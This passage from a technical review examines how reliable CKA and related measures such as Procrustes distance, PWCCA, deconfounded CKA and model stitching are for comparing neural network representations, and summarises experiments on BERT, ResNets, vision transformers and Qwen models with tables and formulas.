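| Segmentation, fine-tuned, norms removed | 47.5 | 41.5 |

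The differences in ordinary accuracy are too small to be strong evidence, but the differences after removing the norms are large. They show that the two networks store information differently, which CKA alone could not establish. They also suggest that MambaOut's layers may look alike in the heatmaps partly because the same few tokens with large norms dominate them, since CKA depends on the size of activations. Computing CKA on tokens of equal norm would test this.

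Yu and Park removed the scan from VMamba and retrained the network, but the large background tokens still appeared, so the scan isn't the whole cause. They could not determine which other part of the block was responsible.

Fine-tuning for segmentation changed VMamba's final stage considerably, while CKA between MambaOut before and after fine-tuning stayed high at every depth. Yu and Park connect this difference to VMamba's better result after fine-tuning. But MambaOut also gained 6.4 points when the whole network could adapt, compared with 7.7 for VMamba, so changes that barely lowered CKA still improved performance on the task substantially.

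## Scores set by a few directions or a few inputs

CKA weights each principal component by its eigenvalue, so one strong component can determine the score. In wide ResNets, a few images are enough to produce such a component. Since 2021, several groups have studied how much these components affect CKA and whether they make it a poor guide to what networks can do.

### Deleting components from BERT

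In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) compared CKA with PWCCA and with Procrustes distance, which first rotates one representation to fit the other. They tested whether each measure responds to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity).

The specificity test used five pairs of 12-layer BERT models pretrained from different seeds. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from its partner's layer 7 than from any other layer of its own model, so changing the seed mattered more than even a large change in depth. CKA did better, placing the partner's layer 7 closer than the first model's own layers 4 and 10. Procrustes distance could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart.

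Researchers tested sensitivity by deleting principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and training a linear probe on the rest to recognize positive film reviews. They recorded the point at which the reduced layer was first farther from the intact layer than the last layers of two models trained from different seeds were from each other. The probe was 80% accurate on the intact layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

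| Measure | Components deleted before the change exceeds a change of seed | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By CKA, a layer with only about 23 of its 768 components left was no more different from the original than the last layer of another seed was, although the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The threshold depends on how far apart each measure places two seeds. Exaggerating that distance could penalize a measure, but it doesn't explain CKA's poor result, because PWCCA, the measure most affected by the seed, had the lowest threshold.

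Ding and colleagues then dropped the assumption that networks from different seeds should have similar representations. In each of several collections of representations, they took the most accurate one as a reference and tested whether representations farther from it also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations. PWCCA has no values for the ResNets because their layers have more neurons than there were images.

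| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | Matching questions to answers | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT: seed and layer | Film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| BERT: both seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
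| BERT: both seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| ResNet: seed and layer | CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| ResNet: seed and layer | House numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| ResNet: seed | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

CKA had the highest correlations when layers differed in depth, which is also what the original layer-matching test measured. It did worst on deleted components and on HANS, a set of sentence pairs where shared words suggest the wrong answer. The HANS result matters more because it came from 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned with different seeds, not from artificially altered models. Their accuracy was similar on ordinary examples but ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on HANS, and CKA tracked this variation less well than the other two measures did.

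Some differences between seeds therefore matter for behavior, which weakens the case for preferring a measure because it makes seeds look alike. However, Procrustes distance has only a small overall advantage. Its correlation averaged 0.580 over the language tests, compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA.

### A component counts by its squared variance

Cloos and colleagues derived how much a single component contributes. Take a representation, replace the pattern of its k-th component with random noise of equal variance, and compare the result with the original. With many inputs, the noise hardly overlaps with the other components, so

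**CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²**

**Procrustes cosine ≈ 1 − λₖ / Σᵢ λᵢ**

The second quantity is the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance, a score also called normalized Bures similarity. The drop in CKA grows with the square of the component's variance, while the drop in the Procrustes cosine grows with the variance itself. Tests on five sets of monkey brain recordings closely matched both formulas.

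In the earlier example with dogs and cars, networks A and B share only a component that accounts for 90% of the variance. Their CKA was about 0.99, while their Procrustes cosine is 0.9. Cloos and colleagues usually convert the cosine to an angle and rescale it to run from 0 to 1, which gives 0.71. Part of the drop from 0.99 to 0.71 comes from this conversion, because the same step lowers CKA from 0.99 to 0.90.

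They also tracked individual components while adjusting random data to resemble brain recordings. When they maximized CKA, the data reproduced the largest component early and the smaller ones only at much higher scores. On one set of recordings, even data with a CKA close to 1 carried less information about the animals' task than the recordings did.

Deleting components, as Ding and colleagues did, follows a similar rule. CKA between the intact and the reduced representation is

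**CKA = √(Σ λᵢ² over the components kept / Σ λᵢ² over all components)**

Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, deleted the leading component from synthetic data and found that CKA with the original fell from 1.0 to 0.27. The eigenvalues were proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, for which the formula gives about 0.28. A large drop is reasonable here because the deleted component held about 61% of the variance. The reverse deletion is more of a problem for CKA, because keeping only the leading component would discard 39% of the variance and still leave CKA at 0.96. Raju also added noise only to components outside the group that accounts for 90% of the variance, and small amounts of it left CKA above 0.999.

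Procrustes distance reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since losing the leading component in Raju's test affected it much as it affected CKA. Researchers describe the relation between the two measures differently. Cloos and colleagues found, on one dataset, that a high Procrustes score guarantees a high CKA but not the reverse. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states that a high linear CKA does imply a high Procrustes similarity once the representations are scaled.

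Bounds from Harvey and colleagues can reconcile the two results. They allow a large gap between the measures only if the difference between the two Gram matrices spreads over many directions. In the earlier example, the two layers share only a component with half the variance, and 100 others divide the rest. CKA is 0.99 there, but the Procrustes cosine is only 0.5. For a fixed number of directions, the cosine must approach 1 as CKA does, but with 101 directions, a CKA of 0.99 is too low to guarantee a cosine near 1.

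### Moving some of the inputs

A few unusual inputs can also produce a dominant component. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens to CKA in a simple case. Copy a representation, and in the copy move some of the inputs by the same distance in the same direction while the others stay where they are. As the distance c grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches a limit:

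**lim CKA = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] · [‖m‖² / E‖x‖²] · √D** (as c → ∞)

Here ρ is the share of inputs that stay in place, m is their average position in the centered original, and E‖x‖² is the mean squared length of all the rows. D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the representation effectively uses. It ranges from 1, when one component holds all the variance, to the number of components, when they share the variance equally.

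The first factor is small when few inputs stay in place. The second is small when the average of those inputs lies near the center, as it would for a large random group. The third raises the limit for representations that use many dimensions. The direction of the move doesn't appear in the formula. When the move is large, the copy has one dominant component, with one value for the inputs that moved and another for those that stayed. The limit depends on how much the original varies along that pattern.

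Now suppose one of 10,000 inputs becomes an outlier. After centering, moving one input is the same as moving the other 9,999 in the opposite direction, so we can treat the outlier as the one input that stays in place. Then ρ is 1/10,000 and the first factor is 1/9,999, or about 0.0001. If this input originally had a typical length, the second factor is 1. With an effective dimension of 100, the third factor is 10. The limit is therefore about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 inputs are arranged exactly as before.

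The outlier has to be extreme. In this example, CKA is still about 0.7 when the input has moved roughly 32 times the typical length of a row, and it falls to about 0.1 at 100 times. When Davari and colleagues moved one image's representation in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, CKA also fell sharply only after a long move. But trained networks do produce values this large, for example at the first token in many language models.

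Moving a larger group of points changes CKA over a much shorter distance. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from each of two neighboring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. The points within each cube kept their arrangement, but CKA quickly fell below 0.2. The theorem gives a limit of about 0.11. Distance-based CKA also fell below 0.2, except at a setting that counts only very close points as similar.

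A move like this need not affect what the network computes, because the next layer's output stays the same if its weights are perpendicular to the direction of the move. Davari and colleagues moved one class of CIFAR-10 images in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped to almost 0, but a single linear classifier could still separate the classes in both the original and moved versions with more than 90% accuracy.

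### Heatmaps made to order

Davari and colleagues next tried to change the CKA heatmap of a trained network without changing its answers. They trained it further both to reproduce its original outputs and to match a heatmap they chose. The procedure gave the heatmap objective less weight whenever accuracy fell too far. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Network | Original | First and last layer made alike | All layers made alike | All layers made different |
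|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear CKA | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Convolutional, distance-based CKA | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Vision transformer | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 85.2 |

They could even make the convolutional network's heatmap resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow or a sword, with accuracies of 85.3% to 85.7%. Making all layers of the vision transformer different reduced accuracy more, by 3.5 percentage points, so some heatmaps require a larger loss of accuracy than others.

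The networks also behaved similarly on images unlike those in training. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the original convolutional network averaged 66.0%, and the three altered versions in the table's first row averaged between 65.5% and 66.0%.

The same method removed the block structure from 34-layer ResNets with two, four and five times the standard width. Their heatmaps became nearly identical to the target, the heatmap of a standard-width network, while accuracy changed by −0.6, +0.4 and −0.5 percentage points. The heatmaps still resembled the target when the researchers ran the networks on microscope images of tissue. This agrees with the earlier finding that penalizing the dominant component removes the block structure without reducing accuracy.

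To find out how the training had changed the heatmap, Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers they had made alike. Part of one class now lay far from all the other images, in a single direction. The training objective did not require this shift, but it is the kind the theorem describes. Training probably produced it because it is an easy way to change CKA without changing the network's predictions.

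### Does ordinary training produce such cases?

Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to discredit CKA or the work that relies on it, because many applications may never involve the changes they studied. They advise particular caution with models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as pretrained models downloaded from the internet.

The optimized heatmaps show that accuracy doesn't determine CKA. Ordinary training doesn't optimize for CKA, so this result doesn't show that heatmaps from ordinary training are misleading. The altered networks also differ internally from the originals, and the change in CKA correctly reflects that, but it would be a mistake to infer that the networks solve the task differently.

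But dominant components also arise without anyone seeking them. They produced the blocks in wide ResNets, and one may explain the near-zero scores between languages in the Normformer model. *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in current language models, comparing Qwen3-1.7B-Base with its planned teacher, the larger Qwen3-4B. Before any training with that teacher, CKA between middle layers was as high as 0.99, although the smaller model scored 24.5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and the larger scored 82.9.

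The gap in scores is weak evidence by itself, since two models could represent a problem similarly in their middle layers and differ in how well they solve it. Removing a few neurons with very large activations gives better evidence. With these neurons included, CKA scores in the middle of the heatmap averaged 0.98 and varied so little that many layers of the small model had their best match in the same few layers of the large one. Without them, the best matches moved closer to the same relative depth. Large components can therefore interfere with layer matching as well as inflate CKA scores. Even after the removal, layers 16 to 26 of the large model were still not the best match for any layer of the small one.

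### Are large components the important ones?

Kornblith and colleagues deliberately gave high-variance directions more weight, partly because training makes progress along them first. If these directions carry most of the information a network uses, it is reasonable for a similarity measure to give low-variance directions little weight.

Yang and colleagues found some support for this when they trained the smaller Qwen model to imitate the larger one's internal activations. Leaving the enormous activations out of the target lowered the final MATH-500 score from 11.3 to 5.6 when activations at every layer were the only target, and from about 56 to 45 when the model also learned from the larger model's next-word predictions. These are single runs, and they show that the enormous activations are useful as a training target, not that they should dominate a similarity score.

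In BERT, by contrast, small components contained much of the information about whether a review was positive, and CKA was the weakest of the three measures at tracking performance on HANS. Harvey and colleagues interpret CKA as the average agreement between decoders over random targets, but sentiment is one particular target and may lie mostly along small components.

Kornblith and colleagues show that a regularized form of CCA, suitably normalized, covers the range between CCA, which weights all components equally, and CKA, which weights large components much more heavily. Linear regression is an intermediate case. If two layers look alike at every level of regularization, that conclusion doesn't depend on how much weight small components get.

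### Two kinds of error

Large components and extreme inputs can raise or lower CKA, depending on whether both layers have them.

| What dominates or disturbs the comparison | How the layers otherwise compare | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| A large component that both layers share | Smaller components differ | High |
| The same extreme inputs in both layers | Other inputs have different arrangements | High |
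| A large component that differs between the layers | Smaller components agree | Low |
| Extreme inputs in only one layer | Other inputs have the same arrangement | Low |
| Strong noise across many neurons of one layer | The signal is the same | Low |
| Many copies of different neurons | The information is the same | Low |

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives how far noise can lower the CKA score. If two representations are identical except that one also contains strong noise in many neurons, their CKA is at most about √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the shared signal and P is the number of inputs. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.1.

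*Contravariance Theory* points out that duplicating neurons also changes CKA. Suppose two networks have the same two uncorrelated neurons, with equal variance. If one network has 100 copies of the first neuron and the other has 100 copies of the second, CKA is 200/10,001, or about 0.02. The next layer could undo the duplication by using smaller weights.

A high CKA is therefore good evidence that the largest components agree, but weak evidence that the layers contain the same information. A low CKA shows that the largest components differ, though the layers may still be equally useful for the task. The main risk in claiming that early layers agree across seeds is that high scores can occur despite differences in small components. In claiming that later layers diverge, it is that a few directions or inputs can lower the score between layers that are otherwise alike.

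Researchers can check for both errors by recomputing CKA without the largest component or the most extreme inputs. If a high score falls sharply, it depended on what they removed. If a low score rises, the removed part was masking agreement in the rest of the data. This check matters more for some models than others. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two components explain 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and the GPT-2 models, whereas in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model it takes hundreds to explain that much at every depth. The choice of tokens may also matter, because an earlier study found a dominant direction in Llama 3 8B caused by the first token of the text.

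## Whether similar early layers reflect learning or the shared input

Early layers could agree across seeds because the networks receive the same inputs, rather than because of training. Researchers compare two networks by running the same images or sentences through both. Two photographs of ships on blue water already have similar pixels, and a first layer that changes its input only a little will leave them similar. Two such layers will have nearly the same Gram matrix, and so a high CKA, whatever the networks have learned.

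A simple case shows how strong this effect can be. Take a convolutional layer with many random filters and no nonlinear function. Each filter multiplies a small patch of the image by its weights and adds up the results. Over many random filters, the product of the responses to two patches averages out to a constant times the inner product of the patches themselves. Away from the edges, every pixel belongs to the same number of patches, so adding up over all positions gives

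layer's inner product of two images ≈ constant × inner product of their pixels

The constant doesn't affect CKA, so even with no filters in common, two wide, untrained layers of this kind would score close to 1 with each other and with the raw pixels.

### True labels, random labels and no training

Davari and colleagues tested whether early layers need useful training to have high CKA with each other. They trained one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, trained another on the same images with random labels, and left a third untrained. In the early layers, CKA was relatively high between the normally trained network and each of the other two. In the first two layers, it was relatively high whether the networks started from the same random weights or different ones.

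The filters in those two layers looked very different across the three networks. This is limited evidence that the layers represent images differently, because mixing a set of filters by a rotation changes how each one looks but not the inner products between images. Linear probes are more informative. Their test accuracy differed between the three networks, so layers with high CKA were not equally useful for classification. The useful information may lie in small components, as it did for film reviews in BERT.

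The experiment shows that a high score between early layers does not prove that their features are similar or equally good. Normally trained networks could still share learned features in addition to the similarity that comes from the input images. Finding out whether they do requires separating the effect of learning from the effect of the shared input.

### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

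Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, proposed a correction called deconfounded CKA. Let K be a layer's Gram matrix and K⁰ the Gram matrix of the raw inputs. The correction subtracts as much of K⁰ as best explains K:

**K′ = K − αK⁰, where α = ⟨K, K⁰⟩ / ⟨K⁰, K⁰⟩**

The angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. The same calculation gives a remainder for each network. A remainder can have negative eigenvalues, which a Gram matrix cannot, so Cui and colleagues set these to zero and rescale the other eigenvalues. They then compute CKA between the two remainders.

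Without that repair, and with centered inputs, the result depends on just three ordinary CKA scores. Call the score between the two layers c₁₂, and their scores with the raw inputs c₁₀ and c₂₀. Then

**deconfounded CKA ≈ (c₁₂ − c₁₀c₂₀) / √((1 − c₁₀²)(1 − c₂₀²))**

If both layers score 0.9 with the inputs and 0.81 with each other, the inputs explain all of their similarity and the corrected score is 0. If they instead score 0.95 with each other, the corrected score is 0.74. When layers are very similar to the inputs, small changes in the original scores can change the corrected score a lot. If all three scores are 0.99, the corrected score is 0.50, and lowering the score between the layers to 0.985 halves it to 0.25. With scores of 0.99 with the inputs, the subtraction removes 98% of each layer's matrix (measured by its squared entries), so the corrected score depends on the remaining 2%.

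Cui and colleagues illustrate the problem with the first layer of ResNet-18. They made two random networks by adding noise to every weight of a network trained on ImageNet, and compared them on 20 CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Deconfounding reversed the order, giving 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. The example is weak evidence about separate training runs, though, because it uses only 20 images and the fine-tuned copy started from the other network's weights.

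Their larger test does compare separate runs. They trained 50 ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and compared each with the ImageNet network. The table gives the percentage of these pairs that scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks, which they made by either adding large noise to the ImageNet network's weights or shuffling them.

| Block | CKA, against noise | CKA, against shuffling | Deconfounded, against noise | Deconfounded, against shuffling |
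|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 28 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is good evidence that early layers agree partly because of training. The networks had different starting weights and different training images, yet their first four blocks were more alike than those of random networks, even after the correction. In the first block, every trained pair also scored higher than the random pairs on ordinary CKA, so the reversal in the 20-image example does not always occur.

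In the last three blocks, the trained pairs scored far below the random ones. Cui and colleagues think this is because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes. They acknowledge that the correction assumes the inputs' contribution adds to the rest, which is less plausible after many nonlinear layers. Subtracting the previous layer's Gram matrix instead of the inputs' raised the share of pairs detected in block 5 from 4% to 78% against shuffled networks. But it lowered the share in block 4 from 100% to 42% against noisy ones, and it discards whatever the earlier layers had in common.

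### Matching, behavior and transfer after the correction

Cui and colleagues compared five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. With both ordinary and deconfounded CKA, each layer's best match in another network was the corresponding layer, so the match doesn't depend on the similarity of the raw images. However, all the networks were trained, as in the original matching test, so the shared architecture may still contribute.

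Deconfounding barely helps predict behavior. Among 50 networks trained from different seeds, the rank correlation between distance from the most accurate network and difference in accuracy on corrupted images rose from 0.139 to 0.145.

The correction made more difference when the inputs varied. Cui and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a trained ResNet-18 and checked whether the noisier copies scored lower across 19 kinds of image corruption. Ordinary CKA reliably separated neighboring noise levels in 18% of cases, and deconfounded CKA did so in 29%. On different samples of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the figures were 65% and 80%.

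Transfer learning raises the same difficulty, because studies of fine-tuning often compare scores computed on different datasets. We would expect a model to change more when its new data is less like the old. Cui and colleagues measured how alike two datasets are by training a classifier to tell them apart and recording its error. They then correlated that error with the similarity between the pretrained and fine-tuned models.

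| Fine-tuning data | Rank correlation, CKA | Rank correlation, deconfounded CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, clipart, sketches and doodles (ResNet-50) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| English, Spanish, Polish and Russian sentence pairs (XLM-R) | −0.36 | 0.92 |

For text, ordinary CKA ranked the languages in roughly the wrong order. Each row covers ten runs per dataset but only four datasets, so reordering two or three of them could change the correlation a lot. Still, the result is reason to distrust rankings of how much fine-tuning changed a model when each score comes from different inputs.

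### Why untrained networks scored lower in 2019

Kornblith and colleagues compared untrained networks with trained ones, not with each other, so the low scores in their 2019 study are consistent with a CKA of 0.99 between random networks. For example, untrained first layers could all keep the geometry of the inputs, and training could change that geometry in the same way in every network, to a CKA of 0.8 with the inputs. Two untrained layers would then score 1, as would two trained layers, but a trained layer and an untrained one would score 0.8.

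The choice of layer matters too. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) put the 2019 score between trained and untrained first layers at slightly above 0.8, so the first layer had kept much of its untrained geometry even there. Davari and colleagues also used larger filters (7 by 7 pixels) in the first two layers and a different training procedure.

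A shared input does not guarantee a high score, since the X-ray networks that Neyshabur and colleagues trained separately scored almost 0 at the first convolution.

### What first layers learn

Training can make the first layers of different networks similar for reasons that have little to do with the task. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) measured how strongly a network's first-layer filters respond to each principal component of small image patches, and correlated these response profiles between networks.

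| First layers compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seeds | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Two architectures (VGG and ResNet) | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Trained and untrained | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

Training clearly changed the filters, and it changed them in much the same way even when the labels were meaningless. But deep networks performed almost as well when Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer at its random starting weights, because later layers compensated.

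They explain the pattern with a simple linear network. If the labels are uncorrelated with each patch component, which they found to be nearly true of CIFAR-10, then after t training steps of size η the response to component i is approximately

**eᵢ ∝ [1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ] / λᵢ**

Here λᵢ² is the strength of that component in the training images. Early in training, the response is proportional to λᵢ, so the filters respond most to the largest components, such as overall brightness. With enough steps, the response becomes proportional to 1/λᵢ, which evens out the components. The formula doesn't depend on the labels, so training can make first layers similar even when the similarity comes from the images.

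Sharon and Dar found a case in which the first layer ends up close to its random initial state. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, long after it had fitted the training images perfectly, using Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. They then compared each layer with itself at different times. Late in training, the first layer had a CKA of nearly 1 with its initial state and was less similar to its state at the earlier epochs with low test error. It was almost as similar to other random first layers that had played no part in the training as it was to its own initial state.

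The first layer moved back toward random only in sufficiently wide networks, those with 52 channels or the standard 64, but not 42 or 32. The effect was also absent in a vision transformer and with plain gradient descent, although first-layer scores stayed very high throughout training in those cases too. Adam's scaling appears to be necessary. The effect disappeared when Sharon and Dar effectively switched the scaling off by raising its small constant, which prevents division by zero, from 10⁻⁸ to 0.01. By a second measure, based on the decisions of linear probes, the return toward random was only temporary.

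Sharon and Dar present this as a counterexample to Chowers and Weiss, and suggest that their much longer training explains the difference. The measures also differ, which could explain part of the disagreement. Suppose the images vary along two components with variances of 100 and 1, and random filters respond to both equally. If training makes the squared response to the small component 50 times as large as the response to the large one, the variances become 100 and 50. The response profile is now very different, but CKA between the trained and random layers is still 0.90, because the large component still has the most variance.

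### Baselines in recent studies

*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024), one of the few later studies to use the correction, compares ordinary chest X-ray classifiers with versions whose training adds noise to hide individual patients' data. Deconfounded CKA was about 0.9 or higher in the earliest group of layers. It fell to about 0.6 in the later layers of DenseNet-121, and to between 0.3 and 0.5 in those of EfficientNet-V2, where most of the drop came by the third of 17 groups. Similarity can therefore still fall with depth after the correction. However, these pairs differ in their training method, so they don't measure how much networks diverge when only the seed changes.

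Other studies that use untrained networks as the baseline get very different results. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that, on two metrics, alignment between trained models is 30 to 100 times as high as between randomly initialized ones. This ratio requires untrained networks to score close to zero, so it can't hold for first layers like those of Cui and colleagues. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examines the layer before the output in untrained versions of 79 architectures and finds, using a measure other than CKA, that they share dimensions far above chance. Since even late layers can have something in common before training, the baseline has to come from the same layers, inputs and similarity index as the score it corrects.

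Without such a baseline, a high CKA between early layers shows that both networks represent the largest differences between inputs in similar ways. They may have learned to do this or largely preserved those differences from the input, as untrained language models also seem to do with repeated words. The results for ResNet-18 suggest some learning in the first four blocks, but a score of 0.95 in another network could have either explanation.

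## What model stitching and other similarity measures find

A finding based on a single similarity index may reflect how that index works rather than how the networks compare. When CKA drops almost to zero between the late layers of two wide ResNets, the networks may really differ there, or a few dominant images may have swamped the rest. Correcting CKA helps only partly, because every corrected version still compares Gram matrices, so methods with different weaknesses provide a better check. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues separate measures that compare activations from measures that compare outputs. They warn that each gives only a partial view, since similar representations can lead to different outputs, and similar outputs can come from different representations. Model stitching combines the two approaches by testing whether one network can perform its task with another network's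 activations.

### Joining two networks

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. To stitch network B into network A at layer 5, freeze the weights of both. Run each image through the first five layers of B, pass the result through a small new layer, and feed that into layer 6 of A, which carries on to its output. Then train only the new layer and measure accuracy on test images. The usual score is

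**stitching penalty = error of the stitched network − error of A**

A penalty of zero means that A works as well with B's lower layers as with its own, and a negative penalty means that it works better with B's. Unlike CKA, the score has a direction and a unit, percentage points of error.

The joining layer has to be weak, or it could learn the task by itself. In convolutional networks it is usually a 1-by-1 convolution, which replaces the channels at each position with weighted sums of those channels, using the same weights everywhere. With 512 channels, it has about 262,000 weights, compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18. Such a layer can't move information between positions, so shuffling the positions in a representation would ruin the stitched network but leave CKA unchanged.

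### Seeds, widths, data and objectives

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) trained pairs of networks from different seeds on CIFAR-10. They used ResNet-18 at three widths, a 164-layer ResNet, a plain five-layer network and a vision transformer, though they trained the transformer on a larger synthetic version of the dataset. They could stitch each pair at every layer they tried, with a penalty of at most about 3 points. Networks trained on separate halves of the data gave similar results.

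Nguyen and colleagues had found almost no CKA similarity between seeds in the late layers of large networks. Bansal and colleagues did not check whether their 164-layer networks also had a block structure. If they did, the blocks did not stop one network from using the other's activations, which would fit the earlier evidence that a few images with simple backgrounds cause the low scores.

The training objective made little difference either. On ImageNet, stitching ResNet-50 networks trained without labels into one trained with labels gave a penalty of at most about 5 points at any layer. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, CKA between a self-supervised and a supervised network ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the penalty never exceeded 3 points. Poor labels mattered more, though only in the upper half of the network. The lower layers still worked as well as those of a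 normal network when the network had been trained only to tell animals from objects, or with half of its labels randomized.

Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, which a symmetric index such as CKA can't. Lower layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. Lower layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but the reverse did not work. According to the appendix of *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, CKA fell as low as 0 between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images, and as low as 0.7 between the narrowest and widest networks.

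As a control, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network into a trained one. The penalty was high in the later layers, so the joining layer had not simply learned the task itself. In the early layers, the penalty was low and CKA was high, so neither measure clearly distinguishes trained from untrained layers there.

### Good matches with low CKA

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues developed the method independently in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) and compared two ways of fitting the joining layer. Direct matching uses least squares to bring the layer's output as close as possible to the receiving network's own activations. Task-loss matching trains the layer so that the stitched network's answers are correct or match the receiving network's.

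With task-loss matching, stitched 20-layer ResNets from different seeds kept nearly all of the receiving network's accuracy at most layers. They kept the least, about 80%, just after the first convolution. Direct matching did fairly well at almost every layer of the 10-layer network from the 2019 matching test but failed at several layers of the other architectures.

The researchers then recorded CKA between the joining layer's output and the receiving network's own activations during task-loss training. In layer 3 of the 10-layer network, performance rose while CKA fell. They also stitched a ResNet to itself with a joining layer that initially left activations unchanged, then trained that layer to lower CKA while keeping the answers correct. CKA dropped below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy, whereas ordinary stitches between different ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92.

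Two layers can have a high CKA score and still match badly. Randomly rotating a layer's activations makes them useless to the next layer, but their CKA with the original activations is still 1.

Csiszárik and colleagues also let the joining layer pass on only 4, 8 or 16 directions. Accuracy was much better when they chose the directions most useful for the task than when they chose those that best reproduced the receiver's activations. So the largest components are not always the ones the network needs, as the deletion experiments on BERT also suggested.

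### Can the joining layer create the match?

The main reason to distrust task-loss matching is that it can succeed between layers at very different depths. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined every block of 16 small ResNets to every block of the others. They expected high accuracy only between layers at similar depths, but late layers also worked well when joined to much earlier layers of the receiving network. Joining early layers to much later ones mostly failed. They suspected that the joining layer was producing artificial activations that the receiver happened to classify correctly, but their test of this, which measured how far those activations lay from the real ones, was inconclusive.

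Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found stronger evidence in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, then checked which layer each method picked as the most similar. The table gives the percentage of correct picks. Guessing would give 12.5% for the ResNets and 8.3% for the transformers.

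| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Different seeds, ResNet | Different seeds, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Task-loss matching | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Procrustes distance | 100 | 100 | 19.2 | 18.3 |
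| PWCCA | 100 | 100 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

Task-loss matching often failed to rank a layer as most similar to itself. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to tell genuine activations from unfamiliar ones. In most cases, the detector completely separated the stitched activations from the genuine ones, even when the stitched network was highly accurate. The main exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. Some late layers produced unfamiliar activations even when joined to themselves, so these results don't by themselves show that late layers diverge between seeds.

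A successful stitch trained on the task loss is therefore only weak evidence of similarity, though a failed one is still evidence against it. Direct matching largely avoids the problem because it fits the stitch to the receiver's real activations without using the labels.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) raises a deeper objection, taken from work by Smith and colleagues, that stitching can succeed even when two networks rely on different features. Suppose one network recognizes ships by their hulls and another by the blue water. Near the output, both have a direction that represents "ship", and a linear layer can easily map one to the other. Athanasiadis and colleagues confirmed this with a network trained on images in which the color of a single pixel indicated the class. Its late layers stitched well into a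 normal network, even with direct matching.

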